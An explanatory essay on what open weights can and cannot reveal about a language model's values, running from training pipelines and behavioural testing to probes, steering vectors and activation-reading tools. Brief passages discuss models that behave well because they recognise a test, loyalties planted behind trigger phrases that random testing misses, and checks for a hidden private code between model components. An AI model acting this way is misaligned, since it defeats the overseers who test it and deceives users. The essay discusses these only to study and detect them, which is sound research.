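# What a Model's Weights Reveal About Its Values, and What They Do Not

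## What a weight file contains and what counts as a model's values

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns input into output. A large language model, the kind used in chatbots and coding assistants, has billions or trillions of them. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI all release models this way, while Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models on their own servers and sell access. Many people believe that a public release lets anyone check what a model is disposed to do. Whether it does depends on what an outsider can learn from the weights, and on how much they can work out about what developers usually keep private, above all the training data and the rules for scoring the model's answers.

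Suppose a company wants a chat model to help its staff compare suppliers. It worries that the model might quietly favour someone, such as the developer, one of the developer's investors or a government. The company downloads Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026.

Most of the download is weights. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion of them in a four-bit format, or roughly 1.4 terabytes. The download also includes a description of the architecture, which specifies the order of the calculations and where each weight is used in them, and a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks each one up in a vocabulary of about 160,000.

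A language model only continues a text, so the company also needs a chat template, the code that turns a conversation into one long text and marks where each turn begins. The template can spoil a test. A contributor to Moonshot AI's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, found that K3's template silently drops any message whose role it does not recognise. One such role is "developer", the label that OpenAI's interface now prefers for instructions. If a tester used that label to tell K3 to be impartial, K3 would answer without having received the instruction.

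The licence allows free internal use, but Moonshot AI requires a separate agreement from larger businesses that host the model for others. It covers the weights, configuration files, code and documentation, but not the training data, and it disclaims every warranty. The model card links to a technical report and lists scores on more than forty benchmarks of reasoning, coding, office work and vision, none of which measures whose side an answer takes. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, Moonshot published its method for collecting training data and some of its training infrastructure, but did not release the datasets.

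All this makes K3 an ordinary open-weight model. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) require such a model to come with its complete weights and tokenizer, a full description of its architecture, and enough code to compute the probability it assigns to every possible next token. These requirements don't cover how the weights were produced.

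### How training produces the weights

Training produces a model's weights by starting from arbitrary numbers and repeatedly making small adjustments that improve the model's results on some examples. NTIA, a telecommunications agency in the US Commerce Department, explains that the training examples therefore determine both the weights and the model's behaviour. The stages of training use different examples and different criteria for improvement.

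Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. The model reads text and predicts each next token. The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. This penalty is near zero when *p* is close to 1 and large when *p* is close to 0, and training lowers its average. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes pretraining its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but has not yet learned to act as an assistant.

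That last distinction has become blurry. The K2 Team follows pretraining with "mid-training", which continues the same prediction task on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text. This text already includes instruction following and records of an AI agent at work, formatted with the chat template. A checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from the end of this stage therefore already behaves in some ways like an assistant, before assistant training begins.

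Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer shows the model example conversations and trains it to produce the answers in them. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of about 3.7 million text examples for Apertus, a Swiss public model. The examples also contain things other than the skill they are meant to teach. In one multilingual dataset, the Apertus team noticed that some of the assistant's answers gave the name of a different model, EuroLLM, and had three other models rewrite the answers.

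In preference training, the developer collects pairs of answers to the same prompt, and people or another model judge which answer in each pair is better. Direct preference optimisation, the method Apertus uses, then raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against the probabilities the model gave them before this stage.

Reinforcement learning trains a model without example answers. The model attempts a task, a program or another model gives the attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The K2 Team trained five specialist copies of its largest model this way, for search, office-type knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while declining to answer where appropriate. The team then combined the five copies' weights into one model, which took a few minutes.

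Developers order the training stages differently. K2-Horizon's largest model went through reinforcement learning and then supervised fine-tuning. Apertus went through supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, then preference training. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a fully open model that had preference training between the other two stages. Each stage adjusts the same weights, and the final file holds only the result, with no record of which stage changed which weight. Developers also choose when to stop training. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that Mistral trained the model for three more weeks before putting the weights online, and that its coding and cyber-defence scores rose.

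### Weights, data and pipeline

*Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three meanings of "open". A model has open weights if anyone can download its final parameters. It has open data if the developer publishes all or a large part of the training data from every stage, including example answers, preference pairs and reinforcement-learning material. It has an open pipeline if the developer publishes documentation and the code for data preparation, training and evaluation.

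DeepSeek V4 has only open weights, which is typical of the strongest downloadable models. Spain's ALIA has open weights and an open pipeline, but closed data. Jupiter-N-120B, from the British company Locai Labs, has open weights and data but a closed pipeline, although Locai built it on an NVIDIA model whose pretraining data are only partly public. Apertus 1.5 is fully open, with open weights, data and pipeline. Zingg and colleagues found no notable model with closed weights but open data or an open pipeline.

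The borders are disputed. NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 without some of its data because it lacks the right to redistribute them. Zingg and colleagues still count the model as fully transparent, while Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, uses Nemotron as the prime example of a model partway along the spectrum. The Open Source Initiative, which sets the standard definition of open-source software, accepts a thorough description of the data where the law forbids publishing them, but Zingg and colleagues consider that too weak. Most releases fall well short of the disputed borders because open-weight developers disclose little about their data, as Islam and Zaman (2026) document in *What Carries Forward?*.

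The later stages of training matter most for a model's values, and even fully open releases leave gaps in what they disclose about those stages. The K2 Team published 21.6 terabytes of pretraining data, but for mid-training and post-training it released the programs that generate the data instead of the data itself. Rerunning them would probably produce similar examples, not identical ones. Apertus's fine-tuning examples are public, but the models that rewrote the EuroLLM answers included Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, whose own training data are closed. Any slant in those models could pass into Apertus through the rewritten answers, and readers might not notice it in the published text.

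### Weights as a compiled program

Weights are in several ways more like a program's binary than its source code. A programmer writes source code, and a compiler translates it into a binary, a file that a computer can run but a person can hardly read. A user can likewise copy and run a weight file without knowing how the developer made it, and can learn very little by looking at the numbers. The Open Source Initiative requires that users get the "preferred form" for making modifications, which in software means source code, and it holds that weights alone don't meet this requirement.

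Marcus's *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight* compares an open-weight release to a cake without the recipe. The buyer can add icing but cannot change the ingredients. Marcus notes that without the data, a developer cannot remove all the Reddit posts and retrain to see whether the model becomes safer, and a regulator cannot measure how far the data lean towards one group of people. The company in the supplier example also cannot look up how much of one supplier's marketing material went into the model.

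The comparison is useful up to this point but then misleads, partly because weights are easier to change than a binary. Few people edit compiled programs directly, but people routinely fine-tune downloaded models on new examples, which costs far less than training a model from scratch. For many purposes, the weights are the form that people prefer to modify.

The comparison is also misleading because having the source, which for a language model is its training data, would not settle the matter. Compiling takes little computation and, with care, is repeatable, so a sceptic can rebuild a program from its source and compare the two files bit by bit. Training is enormously expensive, and two runs of a frontier model on the same data give different weights. This is one reason why users of even a fully open release still have to trust the developer. More fundamentally, source code expresses what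 a program does in a form that a competent reviewer can follow, whereas Zingg and colleagues point out that no such clear link connects training data, or weights, to a model's behaviour. A person who read all 15 trillion tokens would still not know which supplier the model would recommend. Published data would give the company some evidence, but the company would still have to test the model.

### What counts as a model's values

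A model's values are the stable tendencies that determine what it favours when options conflict, across many situations. The definition does not require the model to want or be aware of anything. If a model recommends the supplier that is also best for the customer, a company testing it cannot tell whose interest the model favours. The company needs many cases, in varied wording, in which the customer's and supplier's interests conflict, because a single odd recommendation may be a memorised phrase or an accident of sampling.

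Suppose the company runs such cases and the model does lean towards one supplier. The company then knows what the model tends to do, but not what inside the model produces the tendency. The model might represent the supplier as more reliable than it is, which would be something like a mistaken belief, or it might represent the facts correctly and recommend the supplier anyway. Either model could give the same answers in the company's tests, then different answers in a case the company never tried. The company also doesn't know what the developer trained the model for. The developer may have rewarded recommendations of that supplier, or it may have caused the lean without knowing it, by training on web pages full of the supplier's advertising or on example answers from another model with the same lean.

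In practice, models' tendencies sometimes differ from what their developers intended. The K2 Team found that extensive training on long tasks made its smaller models prone to repetitive loops, and it added a training stage to suppress them. Xu and colleagues found that a public set of safety examples contained refusals of harmless requests and occasionally harmful answers to dangerous ones. Using the set unchecked would have trained a model towards both.

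A published statement of intent is welcome but is weaker evidence than a record of training. Apertus has a charter of principles, which its developers describe as "open values", but only the smaller of the two released models went through the final training stage dedicated to following it. Someone who read only the charter could wrongly assume that it applied equally to the training of both models, but they can check because the Apertus team documented each stage.

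The table sets the questions against the three things an investigator might have.

| Question | Weights | Training data | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the model tend to do? | Run the model on many inputs and record the outputs | Suggests which tendencies to test for | Suggests where high scores and good answers might differ |
| What inside the model produces the tendency? | Read and alter the model's internal calculations | Helps trace a tendency to particular examples | Helps explain why training strengthened it |
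| What did the developer train the model for? | Indirect evidence at most | Shows which examples the developer chose | Shows what the developer scored highly |

### Black-box and white-box access

With black-box access, an investigator can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. This is enough to try prompts, rerun benchmarks and look for signs that the provider has swapped one model for another. White-box access also lets the investigator read and change the model's weights and its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input. The investigator can then analyze the weights statistically and study the activations directly. White-box access does not include the training data or the reward, which are not part of the model.

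Some arrangements fall in between. A few providers let customers fine-tune a closed model through an interface, so customers change weights they never see. A company may also be free to download a model but lack the means to run it. Dell's catalogue lists only one compatible server for Kimi K3, the XE9780 with NVIDIA's B300 chips. A company that doesn't have such hardware and can't afford to rent it can use K3 through Moonshot AI's paid interface. It then has black-box access to an open-weight model, and has to trust that the interface runs the same weights as the public file.

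## Testing behaviour on a fixed copy

If the company rents suitable hardware and runs Kimi K3 itself, it can ask K3 to compare suppliers under conditions that it controls and that other people can reproduce. It could already ask the same questions through Moonshot AI's paid interface, but not under those conditions.

### What a local copy adds

The most basic benefit of a downloaded weight file is that it changes only if someone changes it. Developers often update closed models, sometimes without announcing it. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could recognise prime numbers, on which scores changed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Both of those GPT-3.5 versions are no longer available, so nobody can repeat the test. The company should still record where and when it got the file, and keep a copy, because Moonshot AI could replace or withdraw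 the public one.

A local copy also lets the company test the model without the product around it. A commercial chat service may add a hidden system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message), filters, web search and its own rule for picking tokens. If the service favours a supplier, any of these could be the cause. On its own machine, the company can write the system prompt itself or leave it out. It can also read the exact text that the chat template produces, so it would notice if the template dropped an instruction to be impartial.

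At each step a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, but most closed services show only the token that was chosen. With the weights, the company can also read the probabilities. It can stop a prompt just before the supplier's name and see that one name has a probability of, say, 0.62 and the other 0.35. Asking K3 how confident it is would be a poor substitute, since Michaelov and colleagues point out that models have no direct access to their own output probabilities. Reading the probabilities works less well when a model reasons at length before answering, because the probability of each name then depends on the preceding reasoning. In that case the company has to sample many chains of reasoning, but it can take as many samples as it can pay for.

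These controls let the company run an experiment to test whether K3 favours a supplier. The company takes a few hundred pairs of bids, asks K3 for a recommendation on each pair, then swaps the suppliers' names and asks again with everything else unchanged. If the recommendation tends to follow the name instead of the bid, K3 favours that supplier. The company can publish the prompts and settings so that a supplier who disputes the result can run the same test on the same weights. Such a test is harder for someone who uses K3 through a hosting company, because some hosts serve altered copies.

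Michaelov and colleagues conclude that open weights are enough to reliably test what a model does and to compare models. They also list problems that open weights don't solve. If the test questions were in the training data, the model may be repeating an answer it has seen, and an outsider without the data cannot rule this out. Hardware and software can change the output, and even a perfectly repeatable test can measure the wrong thing.

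### Why identical weights can give different answers

Two people who run the same weights on the same prompt often get different text. Much of this variation is deliberate, because models usually pick each token at random according to its probability. A tester can remove that randomness by always taking the most probable token (greedy decoding). Even then, differences remain because computers round numbers.

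Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format in which the values just above 1 are about 0.008 apart. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first and then adds 1, the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it instead adds the small numbers to 1 one at a time, each result rounds back to 1, so the total is 1.

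Running a language model involves enormous numbers of such sums, and the order of addition depends on the type of chip, the number of chips and how many prompts the computer processes together. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the number of prompts processed together is a common reason a hosted model answers the same request differently at different times. The server groups each request with other users' requests, and the size of the group affects the order of addition. Fixing the random seed does not help, because the seed only controls the random choice of tokens.

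Such tiny errors can change a model's answer when two tokens are almost tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another run of the same model on the same question gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The two answers diverged from that word on. The team tested four small models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation vanished. The two models that did not reason at length varied by less than 2 points on the same problems, presumably because shorter answers contain fewer near-ties.

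In a test of values, a single greedy answer to a close choice may therefore reflect the chip as much as the model. Yuan and colleagues recommend either many random samples with error bars or, for a single greedy run, 32-bit arithmetic. Exact repetition is also getting easier. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, wrote code whose results don't depend on how the server groups requests, although it slows the main calculations by about 20% and the results match only on the same type of chip. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes a system, ReproFuse, that gives bit-for-bit identical results on different types of chip. The company running the supplier test doesn't need exact repetition, because any lean in K3 worth worrying about should still appear on a different chip.

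### Measuring values from choices

The supplier test checks for one bias. To measure a model's values more broadly, researchers have it choose between many pairs of outcomes and build a scale from its choices. The best-known attempt is *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues.

Their prompt describes two states of the world, labelled A and B, and asks which the model would prefer. The model must reply with a single letter. The 500 outcomes range from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The researchers usually asked each question ten times with the options in each order. If a model picks outcome *x* over outcome *y* in 16 of the 20 answers, the estimated probability that it prefers *x* is 0.8. Someone with the weights can read the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly, so they need only one run for each order.

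The next step is to fit a scale. The researchers assume that each outcome has a utility that fluctuates from one answer to the next around a mean μ, with variance σ². The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 apart and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. A computer searches for the values of μ and σ that best match the observed choices. With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, so the researchers asked about only some of them, concentrating on outcomes that seemed close in utility or that they had rarely compared. They then checked whether the scale predicted choices they had not used to build it.

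Mazeika and colleagues did this for 18 open and 5 proprietary models, and found that the scale fitted larger models better. They also counted cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Choosing by coin flip would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest measured utility more than 60% of the time.

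The exchange rates drew the most attention. The researchers measured the utility of saving different numbers of lives in different countries and fitted a curve of the form *a* ln *N* + *b*, where *N* is the number of lives. They then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. GPT-4o appeared to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Because the curves are logarithmic, these rates are very sensitive to the gap between them. If two countries' curves have the same slope *a*, a gap of 2.3*a* gives a tenfold exchange rate, and a gap of 4.6*a* gives a hundredfold one.

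### How far measured preferences hold

Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini by changing the wording, labels or language of the question, adding typing errors, or placing the question after a long software log. The models' rankings barely changed. Critics have since varied other things and found the results much less stable.

One dispute is about whether to force a model to choose. When GPT-4o was offered $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference. Averaging over both orders turns these answers into a 50–50 preference, and doing so made their scales more accurate. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare the lives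 of people from 11 countries on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. It chose "No preference" for every pair of countries. When they removed that option, a ranking of countries reappeared. Neutral answers were also common across the 24 models in *Mind the Gap* (2026), making up between 48.2% and 100% of answers to questions about stated preferences when the format allowed them.

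These results undermine the claim that GPT-4o values a Japanese life ten times as much as an American one, but they don't show that it has no preference between nationalities. A model that has learned to avoid ranking nationalities will choose a neutral option when one is available, but may still favour one nationality when a task requires a decision. K3 has to recommend one of the suppliers, so the forced choice is the realistic test for the company. It would be sensible to run both formats, because a preference that appears only when K3 must break a tie matters less than one that leads it to pass over a better bid.

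The format of a question can also affect a model's answers. Khan and colleagues gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for a number instead of the full answer. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data. In a simulated hiring task, asking the models to explain their reasoning before rating cover letters significantly changed their preferences on three of six cultural dimensions.

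*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) helps explain both sides' findings. The researchers gave five models, four of them open-weight, the same choices either as standalone questions or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. This fits Mazeika and colleagues' finding that different models tend to agree on the broad order, with saving a life above receiving money, and money above debt. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank between at least two contexts, and for the typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Rewording the question had much less effect. In a related test on one Llama model, rewording significantly changed 10% of the comparisons, while changing the writing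 task significantly changed 37%.

Mazeika and colleagues' checks may have been sound, but they varied things that matter little. Asking the question with no surrounding task doesn't avoid the problem, because Trhlik and colleagues found that this produced some of the most unusual answers. The company should therefore test K3 while it writes the kind of document its staff will ask for, such as a procurement memo.

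A single scale may also be the wrong way to describe a model's preferences. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven open-weight models on pairs of items, using both orders, four wordings and random labels. In one set of moral dilemmas, a runaway car must hit one of two people. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, yet strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. No single ranking can produce this cycle, even if the answers are noisy.

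Chawla and colleagues propose that such a model behaves as if it drew one of several consistent rankings each time it answered. On the moral dilemmas, their estimates ranged from one ranking for Gemma 4 31B to nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B. If they are right, averages can hide strong preferences. K3 might recommend each supplier half the time overall, even though each user gets an answer based on a strong preference. However, the inconsistencies are weaker evidence of competing values than they seem, because the models showed similar inconsistencies on the same tests when comparing the populations of American cities, a question with a right answer.

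Even a consistent scale may predict little beyond more choices of the same kind. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted scales for seven models that predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won. Judges who did not know which outcome was promised preferred the work done for the model's favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. The models were able to do better, since judges preferred their work 76.8% of the time when the prompt simply urged them to try hard.

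This is good evidence that a high measured utility doesn't work like a motive. It is less reassuring about advice, because Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work in which measured preferences predicted which charities models recommended and which requests they refused. Recommending a supplier is more like recommending a charity than like writing a better essay.

Here, a value means a tendency that holds across many situations. In the models studied so far, the broad orderings meet this definition but the exchange rates do not.

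### What a clean test record proves

Repeated questioning is good at finding tendencies that show up often. It is much worse at ruling out rare ones. Suppose the company draws 3,000 prompts at random from the ones its staff will really send, and K3 handles all of them properly. If K3 fails on a proportion *p* of such prompts, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the clean record at 95% confidence:

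*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

The company can therefore say that K3 probably fails on no more than about 0.1% of prompts. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. Suppose K3 fails on 1 prompt in 10,000. The chance that none of the 3,000 tests shows a failure is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 74%. The company would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If it sent a million prompts, it should expect about 100 failures.

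Results are easy to misread when the event being tested never occurred. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes an experiment on how models respond when a tool occasionally fails. Each batch had only 50 trials, so at the three lowest failure rates, 1 in 1,000 and below, nearly all batches were bound to contain no failures. None of the 90 batches at those rates contained one, and on a graph this looked as if the effect under study had disappeared.

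Records of multi-step tasks need even more care. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a dangerous four-step task in which an AI agent has failed all ten attempts at each step. They ask how many attempts the agent could make in real use before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. The answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps its progress.

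Anyone with a model's weights can calculate the exact probability of a given answer, which can reveal more about each prompt than an ordinary test does. In an ordinary test, a prompt that would produce a bad answer once in 1,000 tries almost always looks safe. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability of a specific harmful answer to each prompt, then extrapolated from the ten highest-scoring prompts to larger numbers of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten.

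The extrapolation assumes that the worst cases are more extreme versions of the ones in the test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) shows how this assumption can fail when a model has a separate, rare way of behaving. If 1 prompt in 10,000 triggers that behaviour, there is again a 74% chance that 3,000 test prompts include no such prompt, and the model's responses to the other prompts give no sign of it.

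A tester may also worry about kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for calculating an upper limit on the chance that the next output contains a new kind of failure. The paper compares this to estimating the chance that the next animal a naturalist meets will belong to an unseen species. The limit stays valid even if testers keep checking it and stop as soon as it looks good, a practice that would invalidate an ordinary confidence limit.

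All of these guarantees apply only to prompts like the ones in the test. A failure that depends on the prompt has only 300 chances to appear when 300 prompts are asked ten times each, compared with 3,000 when every prompt is different. Someone who plants a loyalty in a model can tie it to a phrase that no tester would think of, so random prompts will probably miss it. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave well for that reason, without saying so, and then more prompts of the same kind won't help.

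## Reading a model's internal activations

When more test prompts won't help, someone with the weights can examine the model's activations, the vectors it computes between the prompt and the answer. At every layer, the model represents each token as a vector of thousands of numbers. Each layer adds to this vector, and the model computes the next token from the last layer's vector. The activations must contain whatever the model has computed about the text so far, but the numbers aren't labeled with what they represent.

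### Probes

The simplest tool for reading activations is a linear probe. It takes one activation, *h*, and returns the probability *p* that some property is present:

*p* = sigmoid(*w*·*h* + *b*), where sigmoid(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

The product *w*·*h* is the sum of every number in the activation multiplied by the corresponding weight in *w*. After adding *b*, a total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a total of 2 gives 0.88.

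The values of *w* and *b* come from labelled examples. Suppose the company wants a probe that detects false statements about suppliers. It collects a few thousand true and false statements about them, runs Kimi K3 on each, and saves the activation at the last token from one layer. It then adjusts *w* and *b* by computer until *p* is high for the false statements and low for the true ones. The company should also test the probe on statements of a different kind, because a probe learns any difference between the two groups, including unintended ones.

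Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tested probes meant to detect whether a model takes a prompt to be a test. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. One probe scored 0.93 on a reasoning benchmark but between 0.44 and 0.49 on three other sets of prompts. Every prompt in that benchmark began with one of two words, and using the first word alone scored 0.97, so the probe had probably picked up the wording.

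Even an accurate probe shows only that a model's activations contain the information. K3's activations will probably reveal which country a supplier is based in, since the bid includes an address, but K3 might still compare the bids on price alone. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how researchers catalogued a great deal of such information between 2016 and 2019, and they warn against concluding too much from its presence. For example, *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites an experiment in which directions for the Big Five personality traits worked well as probes but less well for changing what the model did.

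### Steering as a causal test

To find out whether a model uses some information, an investigator can alter it and see whether the output changes. Steering does this by adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) gives the usual formula:

*v* = mean(*A*) − mean(*B*)

*h* → *h* + *αv*

*A* and *B* are sets of activations from contrasting examples, such as flattering and blunt answers. *α* sets the strength of the push on the model, and a negative *α* reverses its direction.

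Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to character traits and called the results persona vectors. According to *VSPO* (2026), researchers have made them for sycophancy, hallucination and harmfulness, and use them to monitor and counteract shifts in a model's personality. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) describes how to make one. One set of prompts encourages the trait and another discourages it. The model answers both sets, and a second model removes answers that are incoherent or don't show the intended behavior. The activations from the remaining answers serve as *A* and *B*.

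The company could make a vector for favouring a supplier by telling K3 to favour it in one set of prompts and to be impartial in another. It could then subtract the vector while K3 compares bids with no such instruction. If K3's recommendations depended on the supplier's name before the subtraction but not during it, and K3 otherwise works normally, that is good evidence that the direction contributed to the favouritism. The company should also try subtracting a random vector of the same length, since any large enough disturbance will change some answers. Adding the vector and seeing more favouritism would be much weaker evidence, because it would show only that K3 can be pushed into favouring the supplier, which was already clear from its response to the instructions.

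*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) found steering most reliable for traits that affect a text's overall structure and style. It also found that vectors made from one kind of prompt lost much of their effect when the model was summarising or writing emails. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) argues that such failures occur where a concept doesn't correspond to a single direction, for example because it is entangled with other concepts or its direction depends on the context. So if subtracting the vector changes nothing, the company can't conclude that K3 has no loyalty to the supplier.

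A vector's label can also be wrong. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes vectors labelled autonomy, tool use, persistence, risk calibration and deference. They pointed in almost unrelated directions, but they all changed behaviour along a single axis, which the paper calls agency. Someone who tested only the "deference" vector might have wrongly concluded that it controlled deference specifically.

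### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and steering vectors require an investigator to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large dictionary of directions from the activations themselves. It rewrites each activation as a sum

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *fₙdₙ*

where the *d*'s are the directions and the *f*'s show how strongly each one is present. Training rewards an accurate sum and penalises using many directions at once, so nearly all the *f*'s are zero for any given activation. There are usually more directions than numbers in the activation, because models seem to pack in more concepts than they have dimensions by letting the concepts overlap.

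Many of the directions match recognisable concepts, but training doesn't require this. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a person or another model has to name each direction afterwards by looking at the texts in which it is strongest. Researchers usually check a name by testing whether it predicts where else the direction will appear. A name for something that tends to occur alongside the real concept can pass this check and then fail on different data.

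Intervention provides a better check, and Šekrst and Geld give a well-known example. Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to find a "Texas" component that became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced it with a "California" component, the model answered "Sacramento". The swap would have been unlikely to produce that answer if the first component had not stood for Texas. But the method is laborious, and researchers had to analyse this one prompt largely by hand.

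### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, build one by fine-tuning a copy of the model they want to study. The prompt contains a few placeholder tokens and a question, such as whether the sentiment is positive. The researchers rescale the activations to match the size of the copy's own vectors at the placeholders, then add them to those vectors after the second layer. The copy then writes its answer as usual.

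The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. In some, it answers questions about a hidden system prompt. In others, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest, it predicts the words just before or after the activation. The word-prediction examples need no human labels, so researchers can produce as many as they like.

Because this training makes an oracle good at recovering nearby words, the oracle might reconstruct the prompt and answer from that, a problem known as text inversion. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, 2025) calls for controls that can rule this out. One such control is to fine-tune a model on facts about invented people, then give it a prompt containing only a person's name and ask the oracle for, say, that person's favourite food. The answer is in the model's weights but not in the prompt. On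 this test, Karvonen and colleagues' oracles for open-weight models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained copies, so they were recovering some information beyond the text, but not much. The fine-tuned models were right more than 80% of the time when asked an open question directly.

Oracles also answer when they should not. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles, which they did not train to express uncertainty, often guess. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that rewording a question could shift their oracles' scores by 10%. When asked about a case in which a model had withheld an answer about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced a made-up story about memorable brand names. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere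 and colleagues (2026) improved the training in four ways, which made oracles more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable.

### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle can base a guess on the question it is asked. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' paper, which Anthropic published in May 2026, is mainly about natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which need neither a question nor labelled answers. An NLA describes an activation in ordinary English, then checks the description by trying to rebuild the activation from it.

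An NLA has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which the activation *h* takes the place of one token's vector, and it writes a short description of a few snippets. The reconstructor is a copy cut off after the layer that *h* came from. It receives only the description and produces its best guess at the activation, *ĥ*. Training reduces the reconstruction loss, which is the average squared distance between the two:

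*L* = E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer the reconstruction comes to *h*. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − *L* / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

Here *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that always output the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The NLAs for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so their squared error was 20% to 40% of the error from always outputting the average.

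The loss does not require the description to be true, or even to be in English. When the researchers started from plain copies of the model, the verbalizer produced nonsense, so they first trained both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking at a given point in a text. During reinforcement learning, they also penalised the verbalizer for drifting away from this style. To check whether the two parts had developed a private code, they tested altered descriptions. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

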